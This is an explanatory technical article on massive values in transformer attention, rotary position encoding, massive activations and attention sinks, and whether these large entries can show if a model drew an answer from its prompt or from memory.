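# Massive activations in transformer attention and whether they indicate use of the provided context

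## Attention, position encoding and the two sources of an answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Each layer has many attention heads, small units that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors, or lists of numbers, for every token: a query, a key and a value (Q, K and V). The queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value vectors carry the information it reads. In many models, a few coordinates of the query and key vectors, called massive values, are several times larger than the rest.

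Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, argued that a model depends on massive values much more when it takes an answer from the prompt, such as a number hidden in a long text, than when it recalls a fact from training, such as the name of a capital city. Their main evidence is that overwriting these values made performance collapse on tasks that use the prompt but reduced it much less on tasks that rely on recall.

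Such a result can suggest two claims, that a model needs these entries to use its context and that their size shows whether it used its context for a given answer. If the second claim held, someone who asked a model a question about a document could check the entries to learn whether the answer came from the document. But the second claim does not follow from the first. If the large entries have about the same size on every prompt, overwriting them might ruin every task that depends on the prompt, even though their size would be the same for an answer copied from the prompt and one recalled from training. An experimenter has to damage the entries and observe what fails to support the first claim, whereas the second requires measuring the entries on answers whose source is already known and finding a difference.

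### One attention head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, at first for machine translation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the transformer's arithmetic to make the separate functions of an attention head easier to see.

1. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads it and adds its own output to it. Call this vector $x_i$ for token number $i$.
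2. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three matrices that it learned in training, which gives the query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, the key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and the value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 coordinates, whereas the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.
3. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ by a dot product: it multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. It divides the sum by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and the result is the score $s_{ij}$. In a language model, $j$ covers only token $i$ itself and the tokens before it.
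4. A softmax turns the scores into weights: $\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$. The weights are positive and add up to one.
5. The head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of token $i$.

The division in step 3 keeps scores from growing with the number of coordinates, $d$. If the coordinates of query and key were independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product would have variance $d$. Without the division, vectors with many coordinates would give scores so large that the softmax would hardly respond to small changes, and training would slow down. A coordinate many times larger than its neighbours violates the assumptions behind this correction.

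Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what information it moves. Massive values sit in Q and K, so within one head, a large query or key entry can affect the output only by changing the weights in step 4.

A small example shows how much one coordinate can contribute to an attention score. A head with four coordinates has the query (1, 2, −1, 10). Token A has the key (2, 1, −1, 9), and token B has the key (−1, 0, 1, 9).

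| Key | Coordinates 1 to 3 add | Coordinate 4 adds | Dot product | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5 | 90 | 95 | 97% |
| Token B | −2 | 90 | 88 | 3% |

The fourth coordinate accounts for nearly all of both dot products, but it does not affect the weights, because it adds 90 to each score and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Removing it from all three vectors leaves the weights at 97% and 3%.

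If the fourth coordinate of B's key rises from 9 to 10, B's dot product becomes 98, and the weights change to 18% for A and 82% for B. Raising the first coordinate of B's key by one instead would have lifted B only from 3% to 5%. The large entry in the query multiplies any difference between the keys at that coordinate. If the keys agree there, the entry does not affect the weights, however large it is. The size of an entry alone therefore does not show whether the head is giving one token more weight than another.

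A model goes through these steps in two phases, which Jin and colleagues set out because their experiments depend on it. In prefilling, the model processes the whole prompt, and each head stores the prompt's keys and value vectors in a cache. In decoding, it generates the answer token by token: each new token compares its own query with the stored keys, then adds its own key and value vector to the cache. Queries do not go into the cache. If an experimenter alters the keys during prefilling and caches the altered versions, every later answer token meets them. An altered prompt query acts less directly. It changes what the prompt tokens gather from one another, and through that the keys and value vectors that later layers compute and store. (The last prompt token is an exception, since its output gives the first token of the answer.)

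### Rotary position encoding

A dot product does not depend on the order of the tokens, so a model needs some way to put position into the scores. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary position encoding (RoPE), which does this by rotation. RoPE is now the most common choice for standard multi-head attention, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026).

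RoPE splits the $d$ coordinates of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position $m$, it turns pair number $j$ by the angle $m\theta_j$, where

$$\theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \ldots, d/2 - 1.$$

Written out, the pair $(x_{2j}, x_{2j+1})$ becomes

$$(x_{2j}\cos m\theta_j - x_{2j+1}\sin m\theta_j,\;\; x_{2j}\sin m\theta_j + x_{2j+1}\cos m\theta_j).$$

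The value vectors stay as they are.

A head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs. The first pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in a little over six tokens. The pair with $j = 32$ turns by 0.01 radians per token and takes about 628 tokens. The last pair takes roughly 54,000 tokens, so it moves by less than seven degrees over 1,000 tokens. The slowest pairs are called low-frequency pairs. The number 10,000 is a convention, and some models use a larger one. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, uses 500,000, which would lengthen the slowest circle in the same head to about 2.6 million tokens.

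*Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 explainer from the open research group EleutherAI, shows why the positions of two tokens affect their score only through the distance between them. The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotation does not change the lengths, and if both tokens move 1,000 places further into the text, both vectors turn by the same extra amount, so the angle between them stays the same. A query at position 20 and a key at position 15 therefore give the same score as the same two vectors would at positions 1,020 and 1,015.

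Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, write the whole dot product as a sum over pairs. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, pair $j$ adds

$$\|q^{(j)}\| \, \|k^{(j)}\| \cos\big(\varphi_j + (m-n)\theta_j\big),$$

where $q^{(j)}$ and $k^{(j)}$ are the two arrows before rotation, the double bars stand for length, and $\varphi_j$ is the angle between them. The positions enter only through $m - n$.

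Since a cosine never exceeds one in size, the product of a pair's two lengths limits how much the pair can add to the dot product or subtract from it. A pair with long arrows at right angles adds nothing. Barbero and colleagues measure these lengths to see which frequencies could influence the score most. They also note that researchers still dispute whether a high attention score means a real preference for a token. It is therefore uncertain both whether large entries produce a high score and whether a high score means the model used the text.

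How a large pair's contribution changes with distance depends on the pair's frequency. In the fastest pair, arrows that start aligned point in opposite directions at a distance of about three tokens, so a large positive contribution becomes a large negative one. In the slowest pair of the 128-coordinate head, aligned arrows keep more than 99% of their contribution at a distance of 1,000 tokens. A large entry in a low-frequency pair can therefore favour a certain kind of key almost regardless of the key's position in the prompt.

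Su and colleagues also argued for RoPE on the grounds that the link between two tokens decays as the distance between them grows. Barbero and colleagues dispute that this holds in general. The decay appears when queries and keys are vectors whose entries are all equal. When they drew the entries independently from a normal distribution, the expected score was zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that makes the attention weight largest at exactly that distance. The effect of RoPE on distant text therefore depends on the queries and keys that the model has learned.

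Two implementation details affect where large entries appear. The first is how coordinates are paired. EleutherAI's post contains code for two schemes, one that pairs neighbouring coordinates and one that pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. The second scheme puts the low-frequency coordinates at the end of each half, so large low-frequency entries can form two separate clusters. The other detail is that some models rotate only part of the vector. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the score for these models as two sums, one over the rotated pairs and one over the unrotated coordinates, and the second sum does not depend on position.

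### Contextual and parametric knowledge

Jin and colleagues use "contextual knowledge" to mean information that the model obtains from the current prompt. One of their examples is a passkey, a string of digits placed somewhere in meaningless filler text, which the model has to find and repeat. The model can't learn these digits in training, so it has to get them from the prompt. Parametric knowledge is information that training has stored in the model's weights, the parameters that stay fixed while it answers. Their example is the question "What is the capital of the United States?", which the model can answer when the prompt contains only the question.

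The question, however, is also part of the prompt. To answer it, the model has to combine "capital" and "United States", which belong to different tokens, and attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. If the attention heads failed altogether, the model could not tell which country the question was about. Every task therefore uses context to some extent, and contextual tasks also use knowledge from training. Jin and colleagues class school mathematics problems as contextual, for example, but the prompt supplies the quantities while the arithmetic comes from training. The two categories differ in how much information the model has to retrieve from the prompt and how precisely. Retrieving a passkey requires every digit, whereas answering a question about a capital requires two or three words from the prompt, and an imprecise reading of them may be enough.

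If an intervention harms attention in general, the tasks that depend most on the prompt should fail first, even if the damaged entries have no special connection with contextual knowledge. Unequal damage across tasks is therefore weaker evidence of such a connection.

The two sources can also agree. For example, a prompt may state that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. and then ask for the capital. The answer will be right whichever source the model uses, and its wording won't show which one that was. An internal measure of context use would be most useful in such cases, but also hardest to test.

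### Massive values, massive activations and value vectors

The literature uses similar names for different things. Jin and colleagues define a massive value as a coordinate of a head's query or key vectors whose overall size across the prompt is more than five times the average for that head. "Value" here means a number and does not refer to the value vectors in attention.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number in the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. These numbers are very rare. In a short sentence given to LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model, at most four of about 40,000 numbers at a given layer qualify, and they belong to particular tokens such as the first one. Massive activations occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive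 a lot of attention regardless of their content.

Sun and colleagues separate massive activations from a third phenomenon, outlier features, which are residual-stream coordinates that are large at many tokens. A massive value has more in common with an outlier feature, since it too is a property of a coordinate over a whole sequence, although it sits inside a head. The papers do not always keep the words apart. Jin and colleagues at one point treat "outlier" and "massive value" as synonyms, and they contrast their own entries, present from the first layer, with residual-stream activations that they say become apparent only in later layers. Sun and colleagues found the latter already at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and at layer 4 in the larger LLaMA2-13B. (Mingjie Sun is an author of both papers.)

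The value vectors V are the third possible source of confusion, because of their name. Jin and colleagues report that V lacks the concentrated pattern. Barbero and colleagues found the same in Google's Gemma 7B, where the queries and keys have their greatest lengths in the low-frequency pairs but the value vectors show no such distribution. Both findings concern a pattern across coordinates, so V may still contain an occasional large number. Neither finding measures how much prompt content the value vectors carry.

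## How the large entries are measured and where they are found

Jin and colleagues look for massive values one head at a time, and in queries and keys separately. They give the model a prompt of $S$ tokens and record the head's query vectors, each with $D$ coordinates. Then they apply this rule:

1. For each coordinate $d$ of head $h$, square its entry at every token, add up the squares and take the square root. This is the L2 norm of the coordinate over the sequence: $M_{h,d} = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{S} Q_{s,h,d}^2}$.
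2. Take the mean of the head's $D$ norms.
3. Call the coordinate massive if its norm is more than $\lambda$ times that mean: $M_{h,d} > \lambda \, \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d'} M_{h,d'}$. They set $\lambda$ to 5.

The norms of all heads in a layer form a matrix with one row per head and one column per coordinate.

Here is the calculation for a head with eight coordinates and a prompt of three tokens.

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
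|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −20 |
| Token B | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −10 |
| Token C | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Norm | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 30 |

The eight norms add up to 44, so their mean is 5.5 and the threshold, five times the mean, is 27.5. Coordinate 8 passes with a norm of 30. This is 15 times the average of the other seven norms but only about 5.5 times the mean of all eight, because coordinate 8's own norm raises that mean. If coordinate 7 also had a norm of 30, the mean would rise to 9 and the threshold to 45, and neither coordinate would pass.

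### Effects of the threshold and the norm

The same arithmetic limits how many coordinates can pass the threshold in any head. If $k$ coordinates pass, their norms add up to more than $5k$ times the mean, while all $D$ norms add up to exactly $D$ times the mean. So $5k$ must be smaller than $D$, and fewer than a fifth of the coordinates can be massive. In a head with 128 coordinates, at most 25 can be massive, and the other 103 would then have to share less than 2.4% of the sum of the norms.

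The count can even fall when more coordinates become large. Suppose a head has 128 coordinates, some with norm 10 and the rest with norm 1. If 14 have norm 10, all 14 exceed the threshold, but a fifteenth would raise the threshold to about 10.3, and then none would exceed it.

Jin and colleagues say only that they chose the threshold of 5 times the mean empirically. A threshold of 3 would allow up to 42 massive values in such a head, and a threshold of 10 at most 12. Because a coordinate at 4.9 times the mean counts as ordinary and one at 5.1 times counts as massive, the count does not show whether a clear gap separates large coordinates from the rest.

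The norm also combines two quantities that affect attention differently. Let $\mu$ be the average of a coordinate over the tokens and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Then

$$M_{h,d}^2 / S = \mu^2 + \sigma^2.$$

A key coordinate that equals 20 at every token has the same norm as one that alternates between 20 and −20. Yet, rotation aside, the constant one does not affect the attention weights, whereas the alternating one can move nearly all the attention to half of the tokens. (The length of the prompt matters less. It raises all the norms together, so it cancels out when the tokens are similar throughout.)

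Because the rule squares the entries, a single extreme token can make a coordinate massive. For example, if a head has 128 coordinates, a prompt has 100 tokens, and every entry is 1 except for one entry of 60, the coordinate with that entry has a norm of 60.8, above the threshold of 52. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same entry would give a norm of 68 against a threshold of about 160, so the coordinate would not count as massive. The first token of a text often has unusual activations, so it would make sense to run the calculation both with and without it.

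Conversely, tokens that matter a great deal for attention may barely affect the norm. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, examined one head of Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, on a text of more than 800 tokens. In the head's largest rotary pair, only two tokens, an end-of-text marker and the first line break, had keys with a positive dot product with the average query. These two received a large share of the attention, but their keys were close to zero in that pair, so they added almost nothing to its norm.

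The measured sizes also depend on whether the experimenter records the vectors before or after RoPE. Rotation shifts size between the two coordinates of a pair but keeps the pair's length the same. If a fast pair starts with one coordinate at six times the head's mean and the other at zero, many turns will spread the size evenly over both, leaving each at a little over four times the mean. A value that is massive before rotation can therefore fail to be massive after it. Slow pairs hardly turn in a short prompt, so they keep their massive values. Jin and colleagues saved their vectors after RoPE and found no significant difference from the patterns before it, which is consistent with the large entries being in slow pairs. Barbero and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the length of each pair.

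### Where the large entries are

For the language models, Jin and colleagues made their maps from one prompt, a school math problem about a car driving towards a tower. The maps show large entries in the queries and keys of every model with RoPE that they examined, including Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, Gemma 1 and 2, Phi-3 and Mistral. These entries have similar coordinate numbers in different heads. Jin and colleagues found this surprising because each head learns its own matrices, so there is no obvious reason for coordinate 60 of one head to resemble coordinate 60 of another.

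The pattern appears from the first layer onward in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In some heads, it is smoother in Llama-3-8B than in Llama-2-7B, and some key heads in Qwen2.5-7B have peaks only in particular stretches of the prompt. These peaks could reflect the content of the text, but maps from a single prompt are not enough to tell whether they do.

The paper's main text places the massive values in the low-frequency regions, but an appendix places the same kind of pattern in the high-frequency regions for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the image-and-text model LLaVA. The paper does not explain this inconsistency.

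The order in which the software stores the coordinates is a likely source of confusion. Jin and colleagues write RoPE with neighbouring coordinates as pairs, but they observe two clusters of massive values, one in each half of the vector, as one would expect if the software pairs each coordinate with its counterpart in the other half. With that layout, anyone who reads the coordinate numbers as a frequency scale will assign the wrong frequencies to at least one cluster. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) warns of this mistake and sorts the coordinates by frequency before testing them.

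Other measurements support the main text. In Phi-1, only 32 of a head's 64 coordinates rotate, which gives 16 pairs, numbered from 0 (the fastest) to 15. Jonasson plotted the largest absolute entries across all layers and found two bands, one for each coordinate of the slow pairs around pair 12. He also measured the length of each pair's average vector, and the greatest lengths jump between pairs 10 and 11. He found large slow pairs in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Llama-2-7B as well. Because he averages the vectors before taking their length, his method mainly measures the steady part of an entry, $\mu$, rather than the variation around it.

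*Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) gives an example from a newer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In one representative head with 64 coordinates, coordinates 26 and 58 are unusually large. They form a rotary pair, about four fifths of the way from the fastest-rotating pair to the slowest.

Most large entries are low-frequency, but there are exceptions, so low frequency should not define them. Barbero and colleagues found two heads in the first layer of Gemma 7B that make heavy use of high frequencies, especially in their keys. In some Phi-1 heads, the fastest-rotating pair is also large, at an angle that favours the previous token.

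Recent work on compression gives some support to the finding that V lacks the pattern. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that, within a head, the damage an error does depends less on which coordinate it affects in value vectors than in key vectors. This evidence is indirect because it concerns sensitivity to errors, and coordinates of different sizes can be equally sensitive.

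### Counts across different texts

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head's vectors have 128 coordinates, so Q, K and V have 131,072 coordinates each. The threshold of 5 gives the following counts before rotation over ten texts, which include excerpts from novels, technical descriptions and dialogue. The number after "±" is the standard deviation across the texts.

| Vectors | Massive coordinates | Share of 131,072 | Average per head | Standard deviation relative to the count |
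|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1,475.5 ± 22.6 | 1.13% | 1.44 | 1.5% |
| K | 1,496.8 ± 69.8 | 1.14% | 1.46 | 4.7% |
| V | 174.0 ± 10.7 | 0.13% | 0.17 | 6.1% |

On average, a head has one or two massive coordinates in its queries and one or two in its keys, far below the maximum of 25. The value vectors have about an eighth as many as the queries, so Jin and colleagues' finding for V can hold only for the shared pattern, not for single coordinates.

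The texts differ in subject and style, but the query count varies by only 1.5%. This suggests that the count depends mainly on the model, which would make it a poor sign of context use. If the counts for answers from the prompt and answers from memory both had a standard deviation of 22.6 and followed a normal distribution, their averages would have to differ by about 74 for a single cutoff to classify 95% of each group correctly. For keys, they would have to differ by about 230. The ten texts do not show whether such a difference exists, because none came with answers whose source was known.

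A stable total could also hide changes. One coordinate might drop below the threshold while another rises above it, or a massive coordinate might double in size without affecting the count, so it helps to examine the vectors themselves. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studies heads in which each token attends to tokens at a fixed distance behind it. In such heads of Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the queries or the keys, or both, are approximately rank-one before rotation, meaning that all tokens' vectors are close to multiples of a single vector. A large coordinate in that shared vector will be large for nearly every text. Heads that search for content may behave differently.

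*VAR-Q* (2026), a paper on image and video generation models, tests how well the largest key coordinates can be predicted without any input. The size of the rows in the key matrix $W_K$ alone identifies 35–42% of the top 1% of key coordinates, compared with 1% by chance. Including the later fixed steps of the calculation raises this to 55–63%. In these models, the weights largely determine which coordinates are large, and the input has some influence on the rest.

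### Models that normalise queries and keys

Many recent models also apply QK normalisation before they compute attention scores. The model usually divides each query and key by the root mean square of its coordinates. It then multiplies each coordinate by a gain, a number learned in training that stays the same for all prompts.

The division scales all the coordinates of a vector by the same factor, so it doesn't remove massive values. A coordinate that was ten times as large as its neighbours still is. The gains can make it larger still, and *VAR-Q* counts them among the sources of large key coordinates. The division does remove differences in overall length between tokens. In a 128-coordinate head, no entry can exceed $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3, before the gain, so a single very long vector can no longer dominate the norm over the sequence, as the entry of 60 did in the example above.

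*TriAttention* (2026) reports measurements on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 Alibaba model that uses QK normalisation. For each head, the paper examines the rotary pairs that contribute most to the attention scores. Before rotation, the queries and keys lie close to fixed centres away from zero, and the score for this concentration approaches its maximum of 1 in the vast majority of heads. The paper does not count massive values by the rule of Jin and colleagues, so its results cannot be compared with the Llama-2-7B figures. They do show that a strong steady component remains after normalisation.

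### What a per-answer measurement would need

Jin and colleagues' norm is taken over the prompt, so it cannot be used to tell whether a single answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. In a language model, the queries and keys of the prompt do not depend on later tokens. If a model runs the same prompt twice with random sampling and answers from the passage once and from memory the other time, the norms of the prompt are identical in both runs. An indicator for single answers has to use the queries of the answer tokens and the query of the last prompt token, where the model produces the first token of the answer.

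Applying the rule to a single answer token would not be enough either. With one token, the norm of a coordinate is its absolute size, which the rule compares with the average size in the same query. Doubling the whole query leaves this comparison unchanged, but it also doubles all the attention scores, so the softmax favours the highest one more strongly. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes the length of the query vector as controlling how selectively a token reads from its context. That length might be worth testing as an indicator, although a selective token may be attending to an attention sink. QK normalisation also removes most of this information in models that use it.

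The measurement also has to include the keys, because, as *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* points out, neither the query's size nor the key's size alone measures what a coordinate contributes to the score. For an answer token $i$ and two earlier tokens $j$ and $l$, coordinate $d$ changes the score of $j$ relative to $l$ by

$$\frac{q_{i,d}\,(k_{j,d} - k_{l,d})}{\sqrt{D}},$$

with queries and keys taken after rotation. If $j$ is in the passage that contains the answer and $l$ is elsewhere, this quantity shows whether a massive coordinate steers the head towards the passage. An experimenter could add it up over the massive coordinates and compare it with the same sum over the others.

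The experimenter would then need answers whose source is known. One way to get them is to ask the same questions with two kinds of passage, one that states an invented fact the model cannot have learned and one that is irrelevant, so that the model has to rely on memory. The passages would need to match in length and style, or the indicator might only detect that one prompt is longer or contains more names. Cases where the passage and memory agree are harder and would need a further check, such as removing the passage and measuring how much less probable the answer becomes.

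Researchers also have to choose the coordinates before the final test. Among 131,072 query coordinates, about 1,300 would differ between the two groups at the 1% significance level by chance alone. An indicator chosen on one set of questions should therefore also work on new ones, and it should do better than simpler measures such as the total attention weight on the passage. Even a successful indicator of attention would not show what information the value vectors carried from the passage or whether later layers used it.

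Jin and colleagues made no measurement of this kind. The method in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) comes closer. Its diagnostic tool, RoPE Profiler, reuses the queries and keys that a model computes during an ordinary benchmark run, so it needs no additional pass through the model. For individual heads and inputs, it calculates how stable the preference for one key over another remains as the distance changes, and how strongly a score responds to a shift of one token. A per-answer test of massive values could collect its data in the same way. But RoPE Profiler is designed to detect failures caused by position, and does not separate answers that come from the prompt from those that come from memory. Its second measure also divides out the overall size of the query-key products, because size varies so much between heads.

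## Large activations in the residual stream and what changing their size does

A large activation inside a model can matter because it varies from prompt to prompt and so carries information, or because later layers rely on a constant of roughly that size. Setting it to zero removes both the variation and the constant, so either could explain a collapse in performance. In their 2024 study of massive activations, which are the extreme coordinates of the residual stream, Sun and colleagues separated the two explanations by setting the activations to zero in one run and to their average values in another.

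### Zero and own-mean replacement in LLaMA2

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations are in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so most texts have four of them. They appear in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same size until layer 30 of 32.

Over 100 long texts, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, each about 5.5% of the average's magnitude. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviations were only about 1% of the average. A median-sized activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it varied far more relative to its average.

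Sun and colleagues overwrote the activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then measured perplexity on encyclopedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19). A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between five equally likely ones.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy |
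|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | own mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | own mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

The accuracy is an average over five multiple-choice tests on which random guessing would score about 40%, so zeroing at most four activations removed all of the models' ability on these tests. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

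An activation can be written as $\mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is its average over many texts and $\delta$ is its deviation from that average on the current text. Setting the activation to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its mean removes only $\delta$. If the model read information about the current text from the activation's size, that information would be in $\delta$, and the mean replacement would destroy it. Performance hardly changed after this replacement, so the model needs $\mu$ and can do without $\delta$. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as fixed biases, meaning constants that enter the calculation whatever the input.

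This conclusion is limited because perplexity is an average over many tokens and could miss information that matters only rarely. Own-mean replacement also leaves each activation at the token where it occurred. In LLaMA2-7B, one of these tokens is the first full stop or line break, whose position depends on the text. The test therefore shows that the exact size is dispensable, but not whether the location matters. The size may also differ between answers from the prompt and answers from memory, even if the model doesn't use that difference.

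### Zeroing is not harmful in every model

Sun and colleagues ran this test on two closely related language models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated it on many more, each with and without the special marker that many models expect at the start of a text. They computed one mean for activations at the first position and another for activations further on, because the two differ greatly in size. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText with the marker included:

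| Model | Unchanged | Zero | Own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their own mean is harmless in all eight models, but the effect of setting them to zero ranges from none to total collapse. The effect differs even within the Gemma 3 family, where zeroing multiplies the 4B model's perplexity by 25 but barely affects the 1B and 12B models. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

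The way massive activations change across layers only weakly predicts how much damage zeroing them does. Zeroing tends to do more harm in models whose activations jump up within a few early layers, stay level and drop at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, the activations grow in several steps and zeroing does little harm. Gemma-7B is an exception, since zeroing makes its perplexity explode even though its largest activation peaks in the last layer. Activations that meet the same definition of "massive" can therefore be indispensable in one model but not in another.

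### From a massive activation to an attention sink

In the models where zeroing the activations is catastrophic, they are closely tied to attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this connection in Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). (The first author is Shangwen Sun, not the Mingjie Sun of the 2024 study.) Together, this paper and the 2024 study give the following sequence.

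1. An early feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, writes a few very large numbers into the residual stream of certain tokens, above all the first.
2. Every later layer adds its output to the same vector. In these coordinates the additions are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, which therefore persist until one or more late blocks add numbers of the opposite sign and cancel them.
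3. Before each attention step, the model normalises the vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. The massive activations determine almost the whole divisor, so the division pushes all the other coordinates towards zero.
4. The key matrix $W_K$ receives a vector with only a few nonzero coordinates, and these are nearly the same on every prompt. The resulting key is nearly constant too.
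5. In many heads, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys. In LLaMA2-7B, ordinary pairs of tokens mostly have negative scores, while the score with the sink token is slightly positive. If the sink scores 1 and fifty other tokens score −4, the softmax gives the sink 75% of the attention.
6. The head multiplies this large weight by the sink token's value vector, which is also nearly constant. It thus adds almost the same vector to the residual stream whatever the prompt contains.

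Sun and colleagues' measurements of LLaMA2-7B illustrate step 3. In one text, the four massive activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to the first token and the last two to the full stop, normalisation turns each pair into about 55 and 33. It also shrinks an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 at the first token to 0.004. These figures leave out the learned gains, which are the same for both tokens. The attention heads therefore receive practically the same vector for both tokens, even though the full stop's activations were less than a third as large before normalisation.

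The same arithmetic suggests why own-mean replacement has so little effect. The massive activations have a standard deviation of 141, compared with an ordinary activation of 0.2, but *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that a token's massive coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. If these coordinates all rise by 5%, the divisor also rises by 5%, so the normalised vector stays the same and the variation never reaches attention. Zeroing the activations instead shrinks the divisor, which returns the other coordinates to ordinary size and gives the token an ordinary key.

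In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, coordinate 447 of the residual stream reaches about 3,000 at the first token, and normalisation reduces this by a factor of about 100. In a test on one short prompt, scaling the coordinate up slightly just after normalisation increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of the combinations of head and position from layer 4 to layer 11. Scaling it down had the opposite effect. The effect is so uniform because almost every query in these layers has a positive dot product with the key direction that coordinate 447 produces.

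In the middle layers of GPT-2, the first token's keys are much shorter than those of later tokens. The first token still receives a lot of attention because of the direction of its keys, whereas most later tokens' keys point away from the queries.

### The layer and the coordinate where the activation starts

Two other papers from 2026 examine the first step of this sequence. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations emerge in a single layer in models of different sizes and families. In Qwen3-4B, they emerge in layer 7, and strong attention sinks follow in layer 8. In the layer where massive activations emerge, the normalisation before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token's vector much more than the others because its large coordinates coincide with large learned gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it by a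 factor of several hundred.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to one coordinate of the block's input, which in LLaMA-3.2-1B is coordinate 894 in the second layer. In one of their random texts, this coordinate had a value of 8.8 at the first token, where every other coordinate was below 2 in size. They also fed the block random vectors that didn't represent any text. The block produced massive activations when they put the largest number in coordinate 894, but not when they put it in coordinate 0 or 1742.

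The block can amplify so strongly because it multiplies two transformed copies of its input together. A large input coordinate $x$ therefore contributes about $x^2$ times a fixed vector, and for coordinate 894 this vector has the shape of the massive activations. Mao and colleagues explain the amplification in this quadratic way, as did the earlier paper *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. That paper also assumed that the block's nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens, but Mao and colleagues checked six models and found this approximately true only in LLaMA-2-7B.

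They then overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token with a range of constants, for ten sentences, and measured the attention to that token in the next layer. It stayed near 89% for constants of −2.5 and above, and fell to about 46% at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations disappear. That 46% is partly an artefact of the measure, which includes the first token's attention to itself. In a sentence of ten tokens, even attention would give the first token 29%.

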